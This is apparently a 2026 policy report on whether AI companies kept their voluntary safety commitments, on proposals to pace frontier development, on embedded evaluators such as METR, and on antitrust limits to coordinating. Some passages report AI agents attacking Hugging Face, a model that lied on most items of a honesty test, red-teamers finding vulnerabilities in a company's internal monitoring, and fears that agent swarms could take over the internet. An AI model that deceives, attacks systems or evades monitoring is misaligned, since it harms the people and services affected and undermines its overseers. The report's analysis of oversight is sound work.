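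Choosing a trigger is easier for a stock exchange than for a freight market, because a share price is a single public number. Freight prices might look normal while a faulty agent booked thousands of lorries that nobody needed, so the operator would have to watch for other signs, such as a jump in orders or cancellations. If the operator published the trigger, agents could produce a magnet effect within milliseconds, before anyone noticed, but keeping it secret would prevent outsiders from checking that the market was halted when it should be.

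A platform that halted alone would have the New York Stock Exchange's problem in a worse form, because an agent with accounts on several platforms can switch between them almost instantly. It would also lose fees to the platforms that stayed open. Halting alone could work only if the platform, like the Chicago exchange, hosted nearly all the trade in something. Otherwise, an agreement or a law would have to require every platform to halt.

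Leaving each owner to install a private circuit breaker could cause a different failure. If an unusual burst of orders made every supplier's agent stop at the same time, a hospital's agent might be unable to buy medicines.

False alarms also cost money, and a platform may weigh that cost differently than the public does. Suppose each false alarm costs $1 million in lost business and each cascade of failures does $100 million of damage. If one cascade would otherwise occur each year and the halt prevents 90% of them, it saves $90 million a year on average, so it is worth having if it causes fewer than 90 false alarms a year.

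Suppose the platform bears the whole cost of each false alarm but only a tenth of the damage from a cascade. The halt is then worth only $9 million a year to the platform, so it would accept at most nine false alarms and would make the trigger less sensitive than the public would want. The platform might instead halt trading too often if its customers bore the cost of false alarms while it took the blame for any cascade.

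Halts could also be more disruptive for agents than for investors, most of whom lose little by waiting 15 minutes. An agent that stops halfway through a job may have paid for goods without arranging their delivery. Someone would have to decide which unfinished deals stand, and any rule will seem arbitrary to some of the people who lose money under it. After the flash crash, American exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got nothing back.

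## Have companies kept the safety commitments they made voluntarily?

On the whole, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept their promises to test models, publish reports and add safeguards, but have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. All three published their first safety frameworks, which set out when they would stop, in 2023 and 2024, and have since revised them. Unlike American stock exchanges, which must follow regulators' rules for halting trading, AI companies write their own rules, judge for themselves whether a model has reached the danger level, and can change the rules later.

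### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. If it could not add them in time, it had to pause training more powerful models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 worked in much the same way. The table lists some of the main changes since then.

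| Date | Company | Earlier duty | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Test for dangerous abilities every three months | Test every six months | Rushed tests are of lower quality |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Put work on hold, or add other protections, if a model nears a danger level before its safeguards are ready | Adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers do | Some safeguards do society little good unless every developer uses them |
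| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The rival's release would already have raised the danger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Protect models against theft by all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | No duty to protect against any sophisticated insider | Described only as a minor revision |
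| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Follow its own plans and recommend stricter measures to the whole industry | Danger is hard to measure, governments have done little, and one company cannot provide the strictest safeguards |

The first of these changes followed a review in which Anthropic admitted to several small breaches. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so they may have understated the danger. The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic called it minor, but it loosened a security standard in the same month the company first applied that standard to a model.

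In explaining the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had been hard to tell whether a model had reached a danger level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

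Another argument in the new policy is that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose and how it is reducing them, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. A revision in April 2026 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, approve the choice of reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, though any company can do that without a policy. Anthropic dates the current version, 3.4, to July 8, 2026.

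OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to lower its safety requirements only if it confirms that a rival's release has happened, announces any change publicly, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) omits these conditions when it summarises the clause as permission to lower the bar if a rival ships first.

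The clause makes some sense for misuse, because people blocked by one developer can turn to another, but not for accidents. If OpenAI's own agent breaks into a company's network, the harm is no smaller because a rival's agent is also careless. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them, since the others would only have to be slightly more careful.

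### Did companies follow the rules they had?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the main American developers promised governments that they would publish and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputed cases found by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

The clearest case involves xAI, the maker of Grok. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

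The other cases depend on how the commitments were worded. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Critics said that OpenAI's safety framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against pursuing goals of their own, and that OpenAI had not fully provided them. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

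Google promised to run new safety tests whenever an update materially improved performance. That same month, it updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its safety tests of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

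Outsiders could check whether xAI had stayed within its limit because the limit was a number on a public test. The promises by OpenAI and Google were more open to interpretation, and nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle disputes about them before the models went on sale.

Companies also had a mixed record on earlier promises to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose marks.

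### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) brought the claim that companies are retreating from their commitments to a wide public radio audience. It reported on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Most of the evidence came from public documents. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

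The Future of Life Institute's main finding on commitments was that four of nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model neared a danger level. The only other company with a published framework, xAI, had no procedure linking its danger levels to decisions about release. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a framework.

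The experts graded safety practices as a whole, so the grades do not show how many promises each company kept or broke. Anthropic's framework received the best grade, a B−, a few months after the company dropped its commitment to pause. DeepSeek and Mistral, which had made no such commitment, received an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The finding about pauses depends less on the graders' judgment, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

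One of the graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further than those texts support when he said companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's clause, at least, still requires the company to judge that relaxing a safeguard would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### Promises that companies kept

Companies have a better record on promises that require money or staff time than on promises that require them to stop work. In May 2025, Anthropic's models approached the danger level for biological weapons, and the company activated the filters and security measures its policy called for without waiting for proof that the models had crossed that level. Several rivals adopted similar filters. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

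When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised to assess the sabotage risk of every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the first of these assessments in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy did not require this, because Anthropic had judged that the model fell below the relevant danger level.

Anthropic also aimed to build an internal method of finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but outsiders can at least compare the result with a written target and date.

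Promises to improve filters or publish risk reports fit a company's commercial interests more easily than a promise to pause. A better filter lets a company sell a more capable model, and a risk report may reassure a large customer, but customers may leave during an open-ended pause.

### Delays, restrictions and the Hugging Face incident

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its riskiest research and set conditions for restarting it. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Voss attributes the pause to a finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Some business customers reportedly lost access mid-task without warning.

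If Voss's account is right, the framework had some effect. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model as well as before its release, and the company accepted a disruptive pause to comply. But the pause was short, and OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its decision later that month to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of care than a pause after an attack, because it changed a release plan before the public could be harmed.

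The incident also shows how much outsiders depend on the company for information. Hugging Face could give its own account, but it could not say whether OpenAI had met the conditions OpenAI had set for restarting research. This dependence also makes the number of disclosed incidents a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither.

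Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice after it had dropped its duty to pause, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

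Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the pause. Share prices move for many reasons, but the jump is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any delay. They may have thought that a six-week delay would do Anthropic little harm.

Eleven days before the announcement, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is unclear how much the policy influenced the decision.

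A company can evidently be careful without having promised to be, but its rivals cannot plan around a delay they do not expect. Such a delay can reassure them only after it happens, and only if they take it as a sign of what the company will do next time.

A restricted release is not always a sign of restraint by the developer. Anthropic chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

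### Why did the promises weaken?

Companies might weaken a promise because of competitive pressure, because they have learned more about the risks, or because the promise was unworkable from the start. More than one of these reasons may apply to the same promise.

Much of the evidence for competitive pressure comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their rivals' behaviour a factor in their frameworks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

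Competition can also distort the tests a promise depends on. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy put the company under great pressure to find that its models were not dangerous enough to trigger a slowdown. If a test result could stop a company's main business, its staff have a strong reason to find fault with the test. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, a company might test its models more honestly under a softer promise, which is one of the better arguments for rewriting the policy.

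Better knowledge explains some changes well. For example, Google DeepMind added to its duties by extending its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Better knowledge is a weaker explanation for the end of Anthropic's duty to pause, because Anthropic had learned mainly that the danger was hard to measure, not that it was small. Such uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, and Anthropic treated it as one when it activated its biological safeguards in 2025.

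Anthropic could have kept its promise even if no company can protect a model from the best state hackers, because it had promised to provide the safeguards or pause, and a company can always pause. The promise was unworkable only for a company that also intended to keep up with its rivals, so the explanation that it was unworkable depends largely on competition. But the original policy did have defects. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined, and it could not reliably measure when they were required.

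People close to the policy disagree about what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone involved in designing the policy, defends the freedom to revise it. The writer would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if the policy had been meant to carry a strong presumption against later changes. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title replied that the old policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic's employees had never described it as depending on other companies. Both may be right, since a company can intend to revise a promise that others take as firm, but the damage to trust is the same either way.

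Zvi Mowshowitz, though critical of the change, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a similar view but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Each explanation predicts something different about future changes.

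| Explanation | Which promises should change | What should happen if every rival had to make the same promise |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Costly ones become weaker, especially when rivals are close | The company accepts the old promise again |
| Better knowledge | Some become weaker and others stricter, following new evidence | The company still prefers the new promise |
| Unworkable promise | Those that no developer could keep become weaker, even at a company far ahead | The company still rejects the old promise |

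Internal records would be the most helpful evidence of why a company weakened a commitment. If it drafted the weaker rule just after a test showed that its next model would break the old one, competitive pressure would be the likely cause. If the draft followed months of failed attempts to build a reliable test, the company's explanation would be more believable. Outsiders rarely see such records. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a proposal by Amodei to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which might let them see enough to judge the company's reasons.

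On the public evidence, competition is the best explanation for why companies weakened their promises to stop. Four companies weakened this demanding commitment, some of them cited their competitors, and the less demanding commitments mostly survived. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this view, that no company can slow down alone. But a six-week delay that the company can end when it likes is far less demanding than the open-ended pause it promised in 2023.

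A joint commitment signed at the White House in September 2026 may partly test whether companies keep newer promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to measures including independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company's main American rivals made the same commitment, so competition with them would be a weaker excuse for abandoning it. If the companies keep it, that may show only that audits are less burdensome than stopping.

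## Can competing companies agree to slow down or hold a common standard?

The White House commitment of September 2026 is only "morally binding", so no court will make a company keep it. Companies may still keep such a promise if they expect to go on dealing with one another. A company that breaks it gains for a while, but its rivals will stop keeping it too once they find out.

### How an agreement can hold without a court

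In the two-company game with an accident cost of 20, each company earns 5 if both are careful and 2 if both are fast. A company that is fast against a careful rival earns 6. Suppose both promise to be careful in every period, such as a quarter, and each will switch to being fast permanently once it discovers the other has cheated. Let k be the number of periods before a company discovers its rival's cheating. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next period's earnings. A company with a δ of 0.9 values 10 next quarter as much as 9 now.

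A company that keeps the promise earns 5 per period. A company that cheats earns 6 for k periods and 2 in every period after that, so it gains 1 per period at first and loses 3 per period later. Once the later losses are discounted, keeping the promise pays if

3δ^k ≥ 1 − δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 0.25

| Periods before discovery (k) | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
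| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.84 |

If cheating takes one quarter to discover, even a very impatient company will keep its promise. If it takes a year, the company has to value the next quarter at least 71% as much as this one. Poor verification therefore weakens agreements as well as products, because rivals cannot punish carelessness, and customers cannot reward care, unless they can see it. Slow discovery also makes companies reluctant to sign, since an honest company earns 0 while its rival cheats, compared with 2 in an open race.

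δ depends on a company's patience and also on how likely it thinks the race is to end soon. If it sees a 30% chance that someone will win decisively in the next quarter, its δ cannot exceed 0.7. A δ of 0.7 is enough to keep the company from cheating if its rival would discover it within three quarters, but not if discovery would take four.

Unpredictable checks help. If an inspector has a chance q of catching the cheating in each period, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 3q). With a 25% chance, the inspector takes four periods on average to catch the cheat. But because the cheat might be caught immediately, the required δ is 0.57, compared with 0.71 when detection always takes four periods.

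The companies may not need a threat to slow down together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the national security specialist Connor Martin says they see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. This could equally be an assurance game, in which good evidence of the other's restraint is enough for each to slow down, but in either case someone has to provide that evidence.

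### From an open letter to a legislative plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By July 28 it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules.

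That same month Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

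On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

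Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models are far better to study, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Companies can pace themselves in this sense without halting training, as long as they take enough time to align and protect their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

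Under the plan, every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law might prevent such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

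Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, posted "Dario is right." Ninety minutes later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening, Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the episode was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage.

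A social media post commits its writer to very little, but some of the replies included specific plans or proposals. Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators, and that it did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would require such evaluators. Musk suggested that the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have a strong incentive to find faults in each other's models, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them.

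On November 30, Amodei published a sequel with five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains them:

- Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its release or its use inside the company.
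- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a much more capable new model might have to wait before it could help to build later ones.
- Pacing: the law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The sequel relies less on agreement between companies than the September essay did. In it, Amodei wrote that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, and that self-regulation by large technology companies would not be enough. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published the day after the sequel appeared, noted that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

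### What companies have done, and what they would do if others did

Before any of this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 to study the risk of misaligned agents inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. All four also signed the White House commitment. The table separates steps already taken, such as giving this access, from promises and proposals.

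| Company | Steps taken by early December 2026 | Promises and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave METR staff continuing access; delayed pretraining its next model; introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may work on improving later ones | Limits on pace that bind the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra; let outsiders attack its internal monitoring for three weeks | Embedded evaluators; federal safety standards |
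| Google | Took part in METR's pilot | A standards body to test models before release |
| SpaceXAI | Signed the White House commitment | Rivals testing one another's models |

The left-hand column is mostly about inspection. Only Anthropic's delay and waiting period, and OpenAI's decision to hold back a model, slowed either company down, and none of them depended on a rival doing the same. The waiting period slows development only a little. If a company finished a new model every 12 weeks and had to wait two weeks before using each one, the cycle would stretch to at most 14 weeks, a slowdown of about one seventh. The real slowdown is probably smaller, since the company can keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

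Companies offer to do much more if others join them. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company risks little by making this offer while nobody can verify whether its rivals have slowed down. The offer becomes more informative once evaluators are in place, because the company could no longer say it had no way to check.

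No agreement on pace was in force by December. Amodei was still asking Congress for a limit at the end of November.

### How embedded evaluators work

Six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October 2026. They use company equipment and have much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Amodei wants people in this role to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.

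Access inside a company matters because that is where the company would break a pacing agreement. It might train a model it had promised to delay, or use one for research before the waiting period ended, and customers would see nothing for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale either, so a test before release could not have prevented the attack.

How quickly an evaluator could catch a breach depends on how the company words its promise. An evaluator with access to the right logs needs only two dates to check the 14-day wait, so k could be very short. Safeguards take longer to check, but three weeks seems to be enough to find some weaknesses. METR reports that one of its staff spent that long attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the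 same at OpenAI and got a similar result.

The speed of progress is much harder to measure. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

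The public statement was accurate, but only an insider could have known how close it was to being false. If an agreement had set the limit at 2, Anthropic and its rivals could have argued for months about whether they had kept it. An agreement on pace would probably work better if it limited things that evaluators can count, such as days of waiting or computing power used.

### What evaluators may say, and to whom

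Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can redact sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

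That is a fair concern in a race, but it need not ruin an agreement. OpenAI only has to know whether Anthropic has kept to the limit, not how Anthropic trains its models, and METR was able to share its main conclusions freely. But OpenAI would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

METR has shown that it will publicly contradict a company that hosts it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

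One evaluator working at several companies could compare them, which neither the public nor the companies can do. The value of the comparison would depend on the tests. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that an evaluator who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. A shared evaluator would also know several rivals' secrets, making it an attractive target for attackers. The evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

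Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to the right outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems found. Anthropic has set a target of December 15, 2026 for proposing how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

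### From an evaluator to a common standard

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from GovAI, describes four arrangements under which developers would pause after a model showed dangerous abilities. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself and only public pressure holds it to account. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

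By late 2026 the industry had some of what it needed for the shared auditor. METR had worked inside several of the main developers, but none of them had agreed to stop because of what METR found at another. The advantage of a joint pause is that no company loses ground to its rivals by failing a test. But a company that is well behind might not much mind failing a test if that also stops the leader.

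Hassabis's standards body could set a common pass mark, which embedded evaluators lack. A shared minimum is easier to enforce than a shared speed, since the tester can run the same test on every model and see which fall short. As the comparison with FINRA shows, though, the companies cannot make membership compulsory by themselves. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion is a serious penalty because American law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong. An AI developer that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary body and carry on selling. A voluntary body may also set a standard that all its members already meet, because it needs their goodwill.

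Tests before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which are the source of much of the danger that worries Amodei. An agreement that covered both products and research would therefore need a standards body to test models before release and embedded evaluators to check the ones used internally.

### Who should check the companies?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf reports seeing entry-level Anthropic jobs advertised at around $400,000, and expects evaluators who earn a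 fifth as much to apply for one eventually.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many METR employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated.

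METR can answer part of this criticism. It says it is funded by donations and discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, although AI companies also give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should not need Anthropic's money. Its November reviews, which came out after Karpf and Gyges had written, were not the work of an auditor controlled by the company it reviews. But six people is still a very small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and friendships remain a conflict of interest even when disclosed.

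Gyges is right that Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. But in an agreement between companies, rivals punish a violator by speeding up again, so the evaluator doesn't have to. If Anthropic ended METR's access, OpenAI would know the same day and could treat it as cheating. No such agreement existed in late 2026, so Anthropic would have faced little more than some embarrassment for removing the evaluators.

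Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That accusation was already doubtful in September, when Amodei called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and the November essay contradicts it outright. Karpf's better argument is that a company should not design the rules it will have to follow, however sincere its leaders are.

### Are the leaders protecting their position?

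Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked everyone to slow down. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market flotation. (Altman did put off OpenAI's, citing the amount of safety work still to do.)

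The charge has some force. A limit on everyone's speed tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and a small developer would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for compliance. However, a rule that benefits the leader can also protect the public if it frees every company from the pressure to keep up, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

A company's conduct before it gets the rule it wants is better evidence than its motives. Sacks asked for voluntary restraint as proof of good faith, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks partly meets that demand. But the delay was short enough for Anthropic to stay among the leaders, so it doesn't settle the question. The stock market doesn't settle it either. The fall in AI shares in the week after Amodei's first essay suggests that investors didn't expect a profitable cartel, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed at the time,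 and many listed AI companies earn their money by selling to them.

Mowshowitz also objects, but because he wants more restraint than Amodei does. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins by asking what pacing the frontier means and which concrete steps companies are taking now. Both questions are hard to answer from Amodei's description of Anthropic's measures as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". If a promise has no threshold, nobody can show that a company has broken it. The 14-day wait is specific, but nobody outside Anthropic has a right to insist on it, and the company could shorten it next month.

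Amodei could reply that Anthropic's most formal promise, its 2023 duty to pause, did not last either, and that a habit the company has already tried out may last longer than an ambitious rule. The sequel also relies on competition to spread good habits. Amodei tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. Researchers are scarce, and they may be better able than customers to reward safety, since many of them understand the subject and talk to people who have seen the inside of several companies.

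Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. Anthropic says it can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is in the lead. The larger concern is that staying in the lead means building more powerful AI quickly, which pushes rivals to hurry too. Amodei acknowledges this tension and accepts that a company can still raise its rivals' standards to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, sees this as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying to be first.

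## Does competition law prevent companies from coordinating on safety?

US competition (antitrust) law lets AI companies do a good deal of safety work together. But if they agree to release models later or improve them more slowly, they may break the law even if they mean to protect the public. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had made such an agreement.

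### What the law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they caused harm. Price fixing is the standard example. Agreements to limit output usually get the same treatment, because cutting supply raises prices. The Justice Department can prosecute the people responsible, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

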